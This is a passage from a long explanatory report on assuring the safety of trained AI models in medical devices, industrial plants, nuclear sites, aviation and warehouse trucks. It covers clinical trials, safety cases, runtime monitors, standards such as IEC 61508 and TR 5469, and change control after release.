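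Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found a similar pattern among 903 devices. Manufacturers had recalled 7.8 percent of those without a clinical study and 2.6 percent of those with one. Adjusting for other features of the devices shrank this difference. Ren and colleagues' model gives a typical radiology device with no reported safety problems a 4.9 percent chance of recall within a year without a clinical study and a 3.7 percent chance with one. Both estimates are very uncertain, with ranges of about 2 to 17 percent and 1 to 13 percent.

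Whether the device included hardware mattered more. Manufacturers had recalled 12.1 percent of devices that combined software with hardware, but only 2.1 percent of software-only devices. Some of these recalls may have been unrelated to the AI model. Sales volume may also affect recalls. In Lee and colleagues' data, publicly traded companies made 53 percent of the devices but accounted for 92 percent of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push such companies to launch too early, but larger companies probably also have more customers who could notice a fault.

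Recalls are a poor measure of a diagnostic model's safety. A broken pump leaks or stops, but when a model misses a tumour, the doctor may never find out. A device may therefore have no recalls because it is reliable or because nobody has checked it.

### The MASAI trial

In the MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), Swedish researchers checked a cancer detector by following more than 100,000 women after their screening. The trial is among the strongest evidence for any medical AI. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) gives its final results.

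In standard Swedish screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to either this double reading or reading with AI support. In the AI group, a program scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 and helped radiologists detect suspicious areas. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, one radiologist read the mammograms scoring 1 to 9 and two read those scoring 10.

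The main outcome was the number of *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result, either before the next screening or within two years of the last one. The radiologists missed some of these cancers at screening. The detection rates in this table come from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

| | With AI support | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
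| Cancers found at screening, per 10,000 women | 64 | 50 |
| Interval cancers, per 10,000 women | 15.5 | 17.6 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

AI support also cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44 percent. Specificity was the same in both groups, with about 150 false alarms per 10,000 women.

The researchers set out to show *non-inferiority*, meaning that AI support wouldn't increase interval cancers by more than 20 percent. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the standard rate (95 percent confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial met its goal because the whole confidence interval lies below 1.20. It didn't show that AI support reduces interval cancers, because the confidence interval also includes 1.

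The rise in sensitivity also needs careful interpretation. Screening with AI support found 14 more cancers per 10,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only about two per 10,000. Random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of cancers at the start. Part of the gap of roughly 12 may be due to chance. The rest were cancers that would not have caused symptoms within the follow-up period. Finding them early could save lives if they would have become dangerous later, but women whose cancers would never have caused harm were treated unnecessarily.

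*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* favours the explanation that AI support mainly finds cancers earlier, because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. I think this is likely but not settled. Later screening rounds can test it, since radiologists should find fewer cancers in the same women next time if it is correct.

The trial has other limits. Its radiologists were moderately to highly experienced, and the researchers didn't record race or ethnicity, according to Medical Dialogues' *AI-Supported Mammography detected more cancers during screening*. The trial also used an older version of the program, 1.7. In a retrospective study of stored Norwegian mammograms, version 2.1 gave the highest score to 93.5 percent of cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1 percent for the older version. That is encouraging,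 but nobody has repeated the trial with the new version.

However, MASAI measured the program and the radiologists working together, which no test on stored scans can do. A radiologist might trust a low score too much and overlook a visible tumour. If this had happened often enough to outweigh the benefits, it would have raised the number of interval cancers in the AI group.

### Where medicine uses safety cases

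A trial of this size can still miss rare faults. Even if a fault harmed none of the roughly 53,000 women in the AI group, the 3/p rule would only support a claim that it harms fewer than about one woman in 18,000. One such fault might be a network error that attaches one woman's score to another's mammogram. Engineers can look for the causes of such an error directly and address them in a safety case.

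American device makers rarely write safety cases, except for infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into a patient's body. After many reports of patients harmed by pumps, the FDA recommended a safety case for each new or modified pump in *Infusion Pumps Total Product Life Cycle* (2014). The case has the usual claims, arguments and evidence, and should address four main hazards: the wrong dose or timing, the wrong drug, contamination, and injuries such as burns or air in a vein. The FDA lists dozens of possible causes, such as a kinked tube or a user pressing a key twice.

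The FDA also recommends that manufacturers argue separately that their hazard analysis is complete and justify each pass mark they choose. FDA reviewers compare the manufacturer's arguments with reports from pumps already in use, which gives them some protection against safety cases that leave out doubts the manufacturer hasn't answered.

*Final Guidance* (2014), in the trade publication The Gray Sheet, reported that the FDA had softened its expectation that manufacturers always run clinical studies of drug pumps. This is reasonable, since doctors already know that the drugs work and engineers can measure on a bench whether a pump delivers the right amount. The benefit of a sepsis model has not already been established, so a safety case could not replace a clinical study.

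The FDA's list of causes of hazards includes warnings that appear so often that the user ignores them. A safety case for the sepsis model at Michigan would have to explain why nurses will respond to the 246 correct alerts among 1,876. It would also have to cover a delayed blood result, a failed network connection and a threshold copied from another hospital. An accuracy study can supply some of the evidence, but it doesn't require anyone to consider these hazards one by one.

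England requires safety cases for a much wider range of health software, including patient record systems and programs that support clinical decisions. NHS England's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards* explains that the standard DCB0129 applies to developers and DCB0160 to the organisations that use their products. The developer must appoint a clinical safety officer, according to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. A hospital that adopts the product keeps its own hazard log and writes its own clinical safety case report. 8fold Governance's *What is DCB0160* says senior managers must approve this report.

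Having two safety cases suits a trained model well because the developer knows which patients were in the training data, while the hospital knows which patients it treats and how many alerts its nurses can handle. Similarly, the truck's maker knows which people it filmed, and the warehouse operator knows who kneels in the aisles. The arrangement works only if the hospital has staff who can judge the developer's evidence.

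NHS England is reviewing both standards, partly to take account of AI. The consultation closed on 11 September 2026.

### The UK National Commission's recommendations

The day before the consultation closed, the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare published its recommendations. Britain's device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), had set up this independent body a year earlier, and more than 12,000 people gave it evidence. MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) lists four main proposals:

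- *Staged authorisation*, which the Commission compares to a learner driver's L-plates. Hospitals would use a new model under close supervision until it had earned fuller authorisation.
- Monitoring of AI devices throughout their working lives, instead of a single approval.
- A way for the public to look up safety information about a particular device, including adverse incidents.
- Stronger enforcement powers for the MHRA. These would include fines, according to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*.

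The Commission also found that many manufacturers classify their own AI products as Class I, the lowest-risk class, which they can register without an outside check. It thinks some of these products need more oversight before use. It wants contracts between manufacturers and hospitals to state who controls which risks, so that frontline staff don't carry all the responsibility after a purchase. These recommendations don't bind the government, which said it would respond later.

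Staged authorisation, like the staged deployment of driverless cars, would reveal common problems, such as too many false alarms, much sooner than rare and serious failures. Each stage would also need a pass mark, so that a model doesn't progress merely because nothing has visibly gone wrong.

Supervised use alone would not show that patients benefit, as the Epic studies illustrate. The MHRA could get much better evidence by randomising the order in which hospitals receive a model, then comparing patients at hospitals that have it with patients at those still waiting. Someone would have to collect and analyse that data. Jennifer Dixon, head of the Health Foundation, the Commission's research partner, said the real test will be whether the NHS has the capacity, skills and systems to introduce and monitor AI safely on the scale it now needs.

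## Limiting the harm a wrong output can do

A hospital that supervises a new model relies on its staff to catch the model's mistakes. Chemical plants and power stations usually rely instead on a second, much simpler machine that can override the main control system. Engineers adopted this arrangement long before machine learning because they didn't fully trust ordinary control equipment either.

### Separate control and protection

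A chemical plant's *control system* keeps the process running, for example by adjusting the flow into a tank to hold the level steady. A separate *protection system* closes a shut-off valve only if the level gets dangerously high. It has its own level sensor and logic, so a fault in the control system shouldn't disable it.

The tank described earlier would overflow once every ten years without protection, and its shut-off valve may fail at most once in every 500 demands. If the company lets a trained model control the flow, the engineers need a defensible limit on how often the tank would overflow without the valve, but they don't have to show that the model will never overfill it. If they assume once a year instead of once every ten years, the valve may fail at most once in 5,000 demands, which raises the requirement from SIL 2 to SIL 3. The company can therefore compensate for knowing little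 about the model by installing a more reliable valve.

The process industry's standard, IEC 61511, already applies similar caution to conventional control systems. Designers may not assume that a control system fails dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours, or about eleven years, unless it was developed to safety standards. *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) argues that designers must also allot a trained model a share of the system's permitted rate of dangerous failures. A good protection system can make that share large enough for a model to stay within it.

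Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, commissioned two studies of AI from Adelard, the firm behind the claims-arguments-evidence notation. The first, Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), considers it very unlikely that anyone can build enough confidence in the AI component itself. It suggests three claims that a company could make about the whole system instead:

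- The system can tolerate any output from the model. For example, a model might tune a pump within a range where every setting is safe.
- The model could cause a hazard, but other parts of the system prevent it, as the shut-off valve does.
- The model could cause a hazard, but using it prevents a greater one. A robot might make mistakes and still spare workers a dose of radiation.

Showing that every possible output is safe is not enough to justify using a model. Adelard points out that a random number generator would also be tolerable if every number it could produce were safe. Under the ALARP principle, which requires risk to be as low as reasonably practicable, the company must also show that the model is preferable to a conventional alternative.

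### Detection, override, safe state and recovery

*Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) proposes an AI system to help operators who refuel ships with hydrogen, which can burn at any concentration in air from 4 to 75 percent. If hydrogen leaks into an enclosed space on the ship, the system estimates the size of the leak and forecasts where the gas will spread, so that operators can act early. A detailed physical simulation would take hours, which is too slow.

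A conventional emergency shutdown system protects the ship if the forecast is wrong. Its sensors *detect* that the gas has reached the lowest concentration at which it can burn. The system then *overrides* the refuelling process by closing valves and stopping pumps, which brings the equipment to a *safe state*. During *recovery*, people ventilate the space, repair the leak and decide whether to restart.

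The first three steps have to finish before the hazard can hurt anyone. The truck travels at two metres per second and needs up to three metres to stop. If its scanner and controller take 0.2 seconds to react, the scanner must detect a person at least 3.4 metres away. Recovery also needs care, because a truck that restarts automatically could move while a worker is still pulling a dropped box from under it.

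A truck is safe once it stops, but a nuclear reactor still has to be cooled after it shuts down. Just after shutdown, the fuel still produces about 6 or 7 percent of its full heat, which is about 200 megawatts for a reactor with a heat output of 3,000 megawatts. At Fukushima Daiichi in March 2011, the three operating reactors shut down correctly when the earthquake struck. Less than an hour later, a tsunami flooded almost all of the emergency generators. Cooling failed, and all three cores melted.

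The generators were supposed to back one another up, but one flood disabled nearly all of them. Engineers call this a *common-cause failure*, in which one condition defeats protections they had assumed were independent.

Power grids and aircraft in flight have no immediate safe state either. A grid operator who disconnects everything causes a blackout, which can kill people. Such systems need a *fallback controller* that can keep the process within safe limits, perhaps less efficiently than the model, until people can stop it in an orderly way. Engineers can verify a simple fallback controller by conventional methods. But even a verified controller has to take over from whatever situation the model has created, so the switch must happen while the controller can still keep the process safe, for example before a reactor gets too hot.

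### What a runtime monitor can check

A *runtime monitor* is a separate component that checks a system during operation and overrides it when necessary. It usually can't check whether a trained model's answer is correct, because a conventional program that could do so would make the model unnecessary. Designers therefore have the monitor check something simpler. The truck's scanner, for example, measures whether anything solid is too close. It doesn't recognise people, so it also stops the truck for a misplaced pallet.

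Adelard distinguishes three kinds of monitor.

| Monitor | What it checks | Example for the truck | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | Whether the conditions are within the operational design domain | A light meter stops the truck in a dark aisle | Many conditions are hard to measure |
| Health | The model's internal state | The truck slows down when the detector's confidence score is low | The score usually comes from the model itself |
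| Behaviour | What the model or the machine does | A limiter caps the truck's speed, whatever the model requests | Tight limits remove much of the benefit of using a model |

Adelard warns against treating a model's confidence score as a probability. It also advises designers not to rely heavily on detecting unfamiliar inputs, because the monitor that detects them depends on the same training data as the model. Changing the surroundings may be easier. If a warehouse operator installs more lights and a meter to check them, the system doesn't need a monitor to judge whether an image is too dark.

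Monitors can also do harm. A monitor that shuts down a power station unnecessarily puts stress on other safety equipment, and operators who see many false alarms may start to ignore them.

### The truck with a second sensor

Suppose the truck's maker wants to use a cheap laser scanner that isn't certified to level d. The camera's detector misses one person in 1,000, and the scanner fails once in every 1,000 demands. Either device can stop the truck. In a quiet warehouse where the truck meets one person an hour, and if the two devices fail independently, the rate of dangerous events is

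1 per hour × 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1 per million hours

This is at the SIL 2 limit, so it leaves no allowance for the brakes. At ten encounters an hour, it would be ten times the limit.

Now suppose that 1 percent of the detector's misses happen in thick dust that also blinds the scanner. In the other 99 percent, the scanner still fails only once in 1,000 demands. The rate becomes

1/1,000 × (0.99 × 1/1,000 + 0.01 × 1) ≈ 11 per million hours

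This is about eleven times higher, and too high even for SIL 1. The obvious improvements barely reduce it.

| Design | Dangerous events per million hours |
|---|---|
| Failures are fully independent | 1.0 |
| 1 percent of misses happen in dust that blinds both devices | 11.0 |
| The same, with a scanner that fails a tenth as often outside dust | 10.1 |
| The same, with a detector that misses a tenth as many people outside dust | 10.1 |
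| The original two devices, plus a dust sensor that stops the truck 99 times out of 100 when dust is thick | 1.1 |

A certified scanner should stop the truck when dust covers its window, so dust often causes unnecessary stops. Somebody may then adjust the scanner to ignore dust, which creates a different danger. Dark clothing could also affect both the camera and the scanner. A camera may miss a black coat in a dim aisle, and black cloth reflects little laser light, though certified scanners have to detect very dark surfaces.

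Testing two devices separately takes far fewer trials than testing them as a pair, but it doesn't show that they fail independently. About 3,000 trials without a failure would support a claim of one failure in 1,000 for either device, whereas testing the pair would take three million encounters. The maker would need to observe 3,000 detector misses to confirm by counting that the scanner fails in fewer than one in 1,000 of them. At one miss per 1,000 people, that also takes three million encounters.

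The maker therefore needs a physical argument for independence. Engineers can list everything that might blind a camera or a laser, such as dust, steam, low sun, vibration or a shared power supply, and test both devices under each condition. This argument is easier to make for a camera and a laser than for two cameras, and hardest for two copies of one model. Adelard notes that developers can vary the order or selection of the training data to make copies differ, but that the effect is unpredictable and each version needs its own tests. Reordering the training pictures also cannot make up for missing examples, such as kneeling workers.

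### AI in IEC 61508 and TR 5469

According to *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022), the current edition of IEC 61508 doesn't recommend AI at SIL 2 or above. That reading is rather broad, because the entry in the standard's software tables is headed "artificial intelligence – fault correction". It covers systems that forecast and correct faults during operation, and doesn't mention cameras that recognise people. An assessor could still object to the truck's detector for the reasons the paper gives for the restriction, such as the need for predictable behaviour and a testable design.

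*Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (ISO/IEC TR 5469, 2024) is the international original of the technical report whose Indian edition was discussed earlier. It contains guidance but no requirements. Besides the three technology classes, from I (existing standards are enough) to III (no known methods are enough), it has six *usage levels* that describe the AI's role.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Possible example |
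|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and can make decisions automatically | The detector triggers the emergency stop |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, but makes no automatic decisions | A model looks for early signs of brake wear and reports them |
| B1 | Used only to develop a function that can make automatic decisions | A tool writes code for the emergency stop |
| B2 | Used only to develop a function that makes no automatic decisions | A tool writes code for a maintenance display |
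| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | A route planner sends the truck past people more often |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | A separate computer counts pallets |

At level D, designers can use existing safety methods whatever the class of technology. This gives them a strong incentive to put deep-learning models there, since such models are likely to fall into Class II or III. The truck with the cheap scanner doesn't qualify for level D because its calculation relies on the detector to find 999 people out of 1,000. That makes the detector part of the safety function, so it belongs at A1. To remove it from the safety function, the maker would have to meet the whole target with a certified scanner, without counting any contribution from the camera.

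Flehmig and colleagues place their hydrogen forecaster at level D because the emergency shutdown works without it, but its effect is arguably closer to the indirect one described by level C. If the forecast wrongly shows that a leak is harmless, operators may wait when they would otherwise have acted, and the shutdown system will have to activate more often. The forecaster and the shutdown system also use the same sensor readings in this design, so a faulty sensor could cause errors in both. The main safety claim should still rest on the shutdown system, but engineers would have to allow for these effects when working out how reliable that system must be.

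TR 5469 also describes three ways of building a system around a model, which designers can use together. The system can switch to a backup without AI when it detects a possible problem, restrict the model to a set of safe actions, or combine several models' outputs by voting.

Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, objects to how TR 5469 describes the AI itself. TR 5469 divides AI into a *model*, which holds knowledge, and an *algorithm*, which uses the model to draw conclusions. According to TR 5469, engineers can often handle the algorithm with existing methods because it has no safety role of its own. The division fits the truck's detector fairly well, with the parameters as the model and the program that runs them as the algorithm.

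This approach fits adaptive control badly. NASA modified an F-15 fighter so that a neural network could help the pilot keep control when parts such as the flaps failed, and the network continued to adapt during flight. In Ladkin's analysis, the adaptive controller in such a system contains the AI and sends commands to the aircraft. A wrong command can kill people, so the controller clearly has a safety role.

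One of Ladkin's supporting points is weaker. He says TR 5469's algorithm differs irreconcilably from a controller because the algorithm produces a prediction and a controller produces commands, but TR 5469 mentions predictions only as an example. His main objection still holds, and designers of adaptive controllers can't rely on TR 5469's assurance about algorithms.

### Standards still in draft

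The next edition of IEC 61508 will refer to AI more directly. BSI, the British standards body, published a draft for comment that covers Class I software, and Class II software that meets the extra requirements of ISO/IEC TS 22440. The draft scope doesn't mention Class III, so a developer whose detector falls into that class would have no way to comply with the standard.

TS 22440, the successor to TR 5469, will have three parts, covering requirements, guidance and worked examples. BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* says that a joint group of AI and functional safety specialists is writing it, the kind of cooperation the National Academies committee found lacking. The specification isn't finished. ISS's *ISO/IEC CD TS 22440-3*, a page from Serbia's standards body, shows that the comment period on a draft of the examples closed in April 2026. In October, Flehmig and colleagues still described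 the specification as under development.

The revision of IEC 61508 itself is further ahead. Its software part had reached the final-draft stage by June 2026, according to *IEC 61508-3 ED3*, from the Albanian standards body DPS. If the new edition appears in early 2027 as expected, it may refer developers of Class II software to requirements that aren't yet final.

### AI at British nuclear sites

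Adelard's second study for ONR, *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026), suggests introducing AI at nuclear sites in stages. Operators would start with uses that pose minimal safety risk, such as predicting when a pump will need maintenance. They would then move to uses where monitors can keep the AI within safe limits, and attempt safety-critical uses last. Adelard judges that the industry is still early in the first phase of this work.

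It grades the risk of an AI system partly by whether anyone would notice a failure.

| | No effect on safety functions | Minor effect | Significant effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures are easy to detect | Low | Low | Medium |
| Failures are hard or impossible to detect | Low | Medium | High |

This is a useful addition to older schemes, because a plausible wrong answer can remain in use for months. The table can help a regulator decide which projects to examine most closely, but it can't replace a reliability target because it leaves out how often the model fails, which Adelard considers hard to determine.

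ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) reports on a seven-month trial in which regulators and nuclear companies wrote mock safety arguments for two uses of computer vision to find out what evidence each use would need. Both uses involve models that developers train on labelled data and then freeze.

In the first use, a model inspects radiographs of welds for defects, such as pores, that could let radioactive material leak. The companies involved were Rolls-Royce Submarines and the builder of the Hinkley Point C power station. The target is the current industry standard of detecting 90 percent of serious defects with 95 percent confidence. A specialist would review every image in which the model finds a serious defect, but only a sample of the rest.

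That plan deals with false alarms much better than with missed defects. Suppose the model examines 1,000 seriously defective welds, detects 900 and clears the other 100. If the specialist reviews one cleared picture in 20, she will see about five of those 100. Sampling can help the company notice that the model is getting worse, but it will catch few individual defects, so other layers of protection have to deal with the rest. The developers also trained and tested their models only on pictures of defects, so their test results can't be used to estimate how often the system would flag a sound weld.

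The second use is in handling nuclear waste, with Sellafield and Nuclear Restoration Services, which decommissions old sites. In one application, a model estimates how runny radioactive sludge is from the way drops of it deform, and staff use the estimate to decide how far to fill a storage container. In another, a model picks out particular items from mixed waste, and a conventional gamma detector then checks whether they are radioactive. The model currently finds about 80 percent of the items it is meant to pick out. The existing manual process puts no waste in the wrong category, and the companies want to match that.

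The gamma detector is independent of the model, but in this description it checks only the items that the model has picked out. The detector can correct the model when the model picks the wrong item, but it can't find the one item in five that the model overlooks unless somebody also scans the remaining waste. Designers have to check which of the model's errors will reach a second layer, as well as how reliable that layer is.

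ONR found no fundamental reason either use would be incompatible with British nuclear regulation. This is encouraging but limited, because the finding rests on early designs and isn't a formal regulatory position. ONR also concluded that a safety case should start from the model's role and the other layers of protection around it. In some applications, other steps in the work partly made up for the model's errors, so the safety case relied less on the model. ONR added that incomplete requirements make risk assessment difficult, because nobody can say clearly what would count as a failure.

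Britain's Nuclear Decommissioning Authority estimates that automated sorting could save more than £400 million in storage and disposal costs. Savings that large may pressure the companies to rely on the model before they have enough evidence.

### Is a human operator an independent barrier?

Safety arguments often count a human operator as another layer of protection, but process engineers typically assume that an operator responding to an alarm will fail at least one time in ten. Even that assumption requires the alarm to be separate from the failed equipment, the response to be clear and the operator to have enough time. British nuclear designers conventionally allow about thirty minutes before relying on anyone to act.

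A person supervising a trained model may have none of these advantages. A wrong output can look just like a right one, so nothing prompts the person to intervene. Adelard says designers therefore can't assume an operator will intervene. The operator may also see the plant only through the model's display, in which case the same error affects both the model's output and what the operator sees.

If a designer assumes an operator will catch nine in ten wrong outputs, but the operator accepts nine in ten plausible ones, supervision reduces the danger by 10 percent instead of 90 percent.

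Crashes involving partly automated cars show that a human supervisor may not catch the system's errors. Ladkin describes two fatal Tesla crashes in which Autopilot failed to recognise an obstacle and the driver didn't react. In 2018 an experimental Uber car with a safety driver on board killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road in Arizona. The car's sensors had detected her, but its software kept changing its classification of her during the last five seconds before the crash. Uber had also disabled the independent automatic braking system that the manufacturer, Volvo, had installed, and was relying instead on a person whose attention could wander.

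ONR lists similar problems for nuclear sites, including fatigue, lapses of attention and urgent handovers. It also expects safety cases to consider whether staff will lose skills as they rely more on AI. This loss could go unnoticed for years, until the model fails and staff have to take over. Adelard warns that organisations sometimes include a person as a "liability sink", who takes the blame for errors they had little chance of catching.

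Human supervision can still be a real barrier if the operator has separate information and enough time. The operator handling radioactive sludge, for example, can stop and take another measurement, and waiting does little harm. Companies could measure how well this works by inserting known wrong outputs into ordinary work and counting how many the staff catch. Without such a test, a designer has little basis for claiming even that supervision fails no more than one time in ten.

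The truck moves too fast for a remote supervisor to intervene in time, so its safety case should not rely on the supervisor to prevent a collision.

### Attacks on both layers

Multiplying the failure probabilities of two protections, such as one in 1,000 by one in 1,000, makes sense only for accidental failures. An attacker can disable both protections on the same day and choose the worst possible moment.

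In 2017, attackers broke into a Saudi petrochemical plant and installed malicious software, later named Triton, on the controllers of its protection system. The controllers detected an inconsistency and shut the plant down, which led staff to discover the attack. If the software had worked as intended, the attackers could have stopped the protection system from responding and then created a dangerous condition through the ordinary controls. Investigators reported that someone had left a physical key switch in the position that allows reprogramming.

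AI can give attackers more ways into a system, because models often need a steady supply of plant data, outside computers to process it and regular updates from a supplier. ONR says companies have to check the origin of data, models and software from other firms throughout a system's life. The new edition of IEC 61508 will help only a little, because, according to Genorma's *IEC 61508-1 ED3*, it requires designers to consider malicious action when they analyse hazards and risks but otherwise leaves security to other standards.

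In December 2025, the American and Australian cyber security agencies and partners in five other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. *Operational technology* means the computers and networks that run physical equipment, such as pumps and circuit breakers. The agencies ask operators to understand AI's particular risks, consider whether they need it, set up governance and testing, and build in human oversight and ways to fail safely. The agencies also advise that large language models almost certainly shouldn't make safety decisions in these settings.

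The guidance is voluntary and sets no failure rates. Its warning about language models is sensible, but keeping a person involved, as it emphasizes, will help only where that person has the time and information to question the model's output. Asking whether a plant needs AI at all may protect it more, because leaving AI out avoids adding a connection that an attacker could use.

Using different kinds of sensor helps against some attacks. A shirt with a pattern designed to fool the truck's camera wouldn't fool a laser scanner that measures distance. But if a technician can update both devices over the warehouse network, anyone who steals that technician's password can alter both. The maker should therefore wire the scanner directly to the brakes and prevent remote changes to the scanner's settings. The drawback is that a technician will have to walk to each truck to change a setting.

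## Keeping the evidence valid after release

When a technician changes a scanner's settings, the scanner is no longer the same as the one the engineers tested. Similarly, the truck's safety case covers only one version of the detector, running on one computer with one type of camera, in marked aisles where people behave in certain ways. In aviation, certification claims remain valid only within the operating conditions that the developer has declared and validated, according to *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026). Approval has to be this narrow because a test result is evidence only about the system and conditions tested, and applying it to anything else takes a separate argument.

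For conventional software, that argument can be short. If a programmer raises the height in the wheel warning from 800 to 900 feet, reviewers can find every requirement and test that depends on the figure and repeat the affected work. Retraining a network can change all of its parameters, and nobody can trace which pictures each parameter affects. Engineers therefore have to treat a retrained detector as new, even if the developers added only a few pictures.

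### Changes to the model, the surroundings and the people

Evidence can also go out of date when nobody has touched the model.

| What changes | Example | Evidence that stops applying | Evidence that still holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Developers retrain the detector on 5,000 new pictures | Claim 3a's test results, and any record of running without failure | The brake tests, and the records of whom the developers filmed |
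| The environment | The warehouse replaces yellow vests with grey ones | Claim 3b, that the recordings match the warehouse | The brake tests |
| Human use | Workers learn that the trucks stop, and start stepping in front of them | The assumption that nobody steps out less than three metres ahead, and the rating of level d, which relied on people stepping aside | The detector's results for people it has time to detect |

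Grey vests are an example of *data drift*, a change in the inputs a model receives. In *concept drift*, the correct answer for the same input changes, for instance when doctors adopt a new definition of sepsis. A program can easily look for data drift by comparing today's pictures with the training pictures, but it can't tell whether the difference matters. To find concept drift, somebody has to check the model's answers against the correct ones, and a missed cancer may not be discovered for two years.

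A change in how people behave around the system is easy to overlook because the images may look normal. A worker who steps out two metres ahead of the truck looks much like one who steps out at six, but the truck has less room to stop, and retraining cannot shorten its braking distance.

### The FDA's predetermined change control plan

In the United States, a medical device manufacturer generally needs to make a new submission to the FDA before changing a device in a way that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. If every retraining of a model required a submission, manufacturers would have a reason to leave known faults in place. A law passed in December 2022 therefore lets the FDA authorise a *predetermined change control plan* together with the device. The manufacturer describes in the plan the changes it intends to make and how it will test them, and can then make those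 changes without a new submission.

The FDA finalised its guidance on predetermined change control plans for AI in December 2024, and the current version dates from August 2025. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains that the guidance applies to all three routes to market. The guidance isn't binding, but a manufacturer that departs from its authorised plan may be selling the device illegally.

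One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is a program that helps doctors diagnose skin lesions by analysing pictures of them. Its manufacturer would prepare the plan in three parts.

The *description of modifications* lists the permitted changes. The FDA wants a small number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test, such as retraining to improve accuracy or accepting pictures from more types of camera. The changes must keep the device within its intended use. The manufacturer also states whether every hospital will receive the same update, and whether a person or the software will install it.

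The *modification protocol* sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it. The test pictures must be independent of the training pictures, and should generally come from different clinics. The manufacturer names the events that trigger retraining, such as signs of drift, and fixes the acceptance limits in advance. It then compares the new model with both the previous version and the original. If it compared the new model only with the previous version and allowed a loss of two percentage points per update, performance could fall by ten points in five updates.

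If the new model misses a limit, the manufacturer must record the failure and must not release the change. It may repeat the test if it finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan. This exception needs care because a model tested often enough may eventually pass by luck. The FDA also asks how the manufacturer will keep developers from learning too much about test images they use repeatedly.

The *impact assessment* compares each change's benefits with its risks, including bias against some patients, and describes how the tests address those risks. It also covers the combined effect of all the changes, because updates that are harmless on their own can cause harm when combined.

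The FDA's examples show where a plan's authority ends. The last row adapts one about ventilator settings.

| Change to the skin program | New submission? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| It runs on two more smartphones whose cameras meet the plan's minimum specification | No | The plan lists this change, and the program passed the tests |
| It accepts pictures from a heat-sensing camera | Yes | The plan doesn't include this kind of camera |
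| Patients use it themselves | Yes | This brings risks that the plan didn't consider |
| The manufacturer retrains it as planned, but uses a different method to establish the correct diagnoses | Yes | The manufacturer didn't follow the protocol |

### Better on average, worse for one group

Suppose the manufacturer retrains the skin program on new pictures, most of them from clinics with few darker-skinned patients, and then tests the old and new versions on the same 1,000 cancers.

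| | Original model finds | Retrained model finds |
|---|---|---|
| 900 cancers on lighter skin | 810 (90%) | 846 (94%) |
| 100 cancers on darker skin | 85 (85%) | 75 (75%) |
| All 1,000 cancers | 895 (89.5%) | 921 (92.1%) |

The retrained model misses 26 fewer cancers overall, but 10 more on darker skin. The manufacturer can release it if the plan requires only that overall sensitivity not fall, but not if the plan also limits the drop in any group's sensitivity to five percentage points.

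A difference of ten cancers could be due to chance, so the manufacturer should compare the two models picture by picture. Suppose the retrained model misses 14 cancers on darker skin that the original found, and finds 4 that the original missed. If the models were equally good for this group, a split at least this uneven would occur about 3 percent of the time.

A hundred cancers are too few to rule out a smaller loss. The two models disagree about 18 percent of the time here, so the manufacturer would need about 450 cancers on darker skin. If the retrained model is as good as the old one, that number would give the manufacturer an 80 percent chance of showing, with 95 percent confidence, that any loss is less than five points. Collecting that many cancers could take longer than the retraining.

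The FDA asks manufacturers which high-risk groups they will evaluate and how they will detect changes in particular groups after release, but its guidance sets no limit for any group. The best time for a reviewer to insist on a limit for a group is before authorising the plan, because the manufacturer can later release any listed change that meets the agreed limits.

### Aviation, and indicators that can refute a claim

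An American aircraft manufacturer needs approval for a design change that appreciably affects airworthiness. For software, the developers work out which requirements, code and tests the change affects, then redo those parts. This is slower than the FDA's plan, but the developers judge a change they have made instead of one they expect to make. It works only if they report the change to the people who rely on the earlier assessment. Boeing didn't do this when it let MCAS move the tail further.

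The FAA's roadmap calls for extra monitoring of models that keep learning in service. *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* finds that practical guidance for the period after release is still vague or leaves the process to developers and operators.

Change control in both industries is designed mainly for deliberate changes to the system, so a warehouse buying grey vests would not prompt a change request. UL 4600, the safety case standard for self-driving vehicles, addresses this with *safety performance indicators*, which are measurements with thresholds, each linked to a particular claim in the safety case. If a measurement crosses its threshold, the claim is probably false, even if nobody yet knows why.

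Suppose the truck's software logs a miss whenever a certified scanner stops the truck for a person the detector didn't report. The safety case claims that the detector misses fewer than one person in 1,000, which means fewer than ten misses on average in 10,000 encounters. Even a detector exactly at the limit would have less than a 5 percent chance of missing 16 or more people, so 16 misses would be good evidence against the claim. A hundred trucks that each meet ten people an hour would reach 10,000 encounters in ten hours.

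If the operator repeated this check every ten hours, a detector exactly at the limit would set off about 20 false alarms a year. The engineers could set a higher threshold for stopping the trucks and use the lower one to start an investigation.

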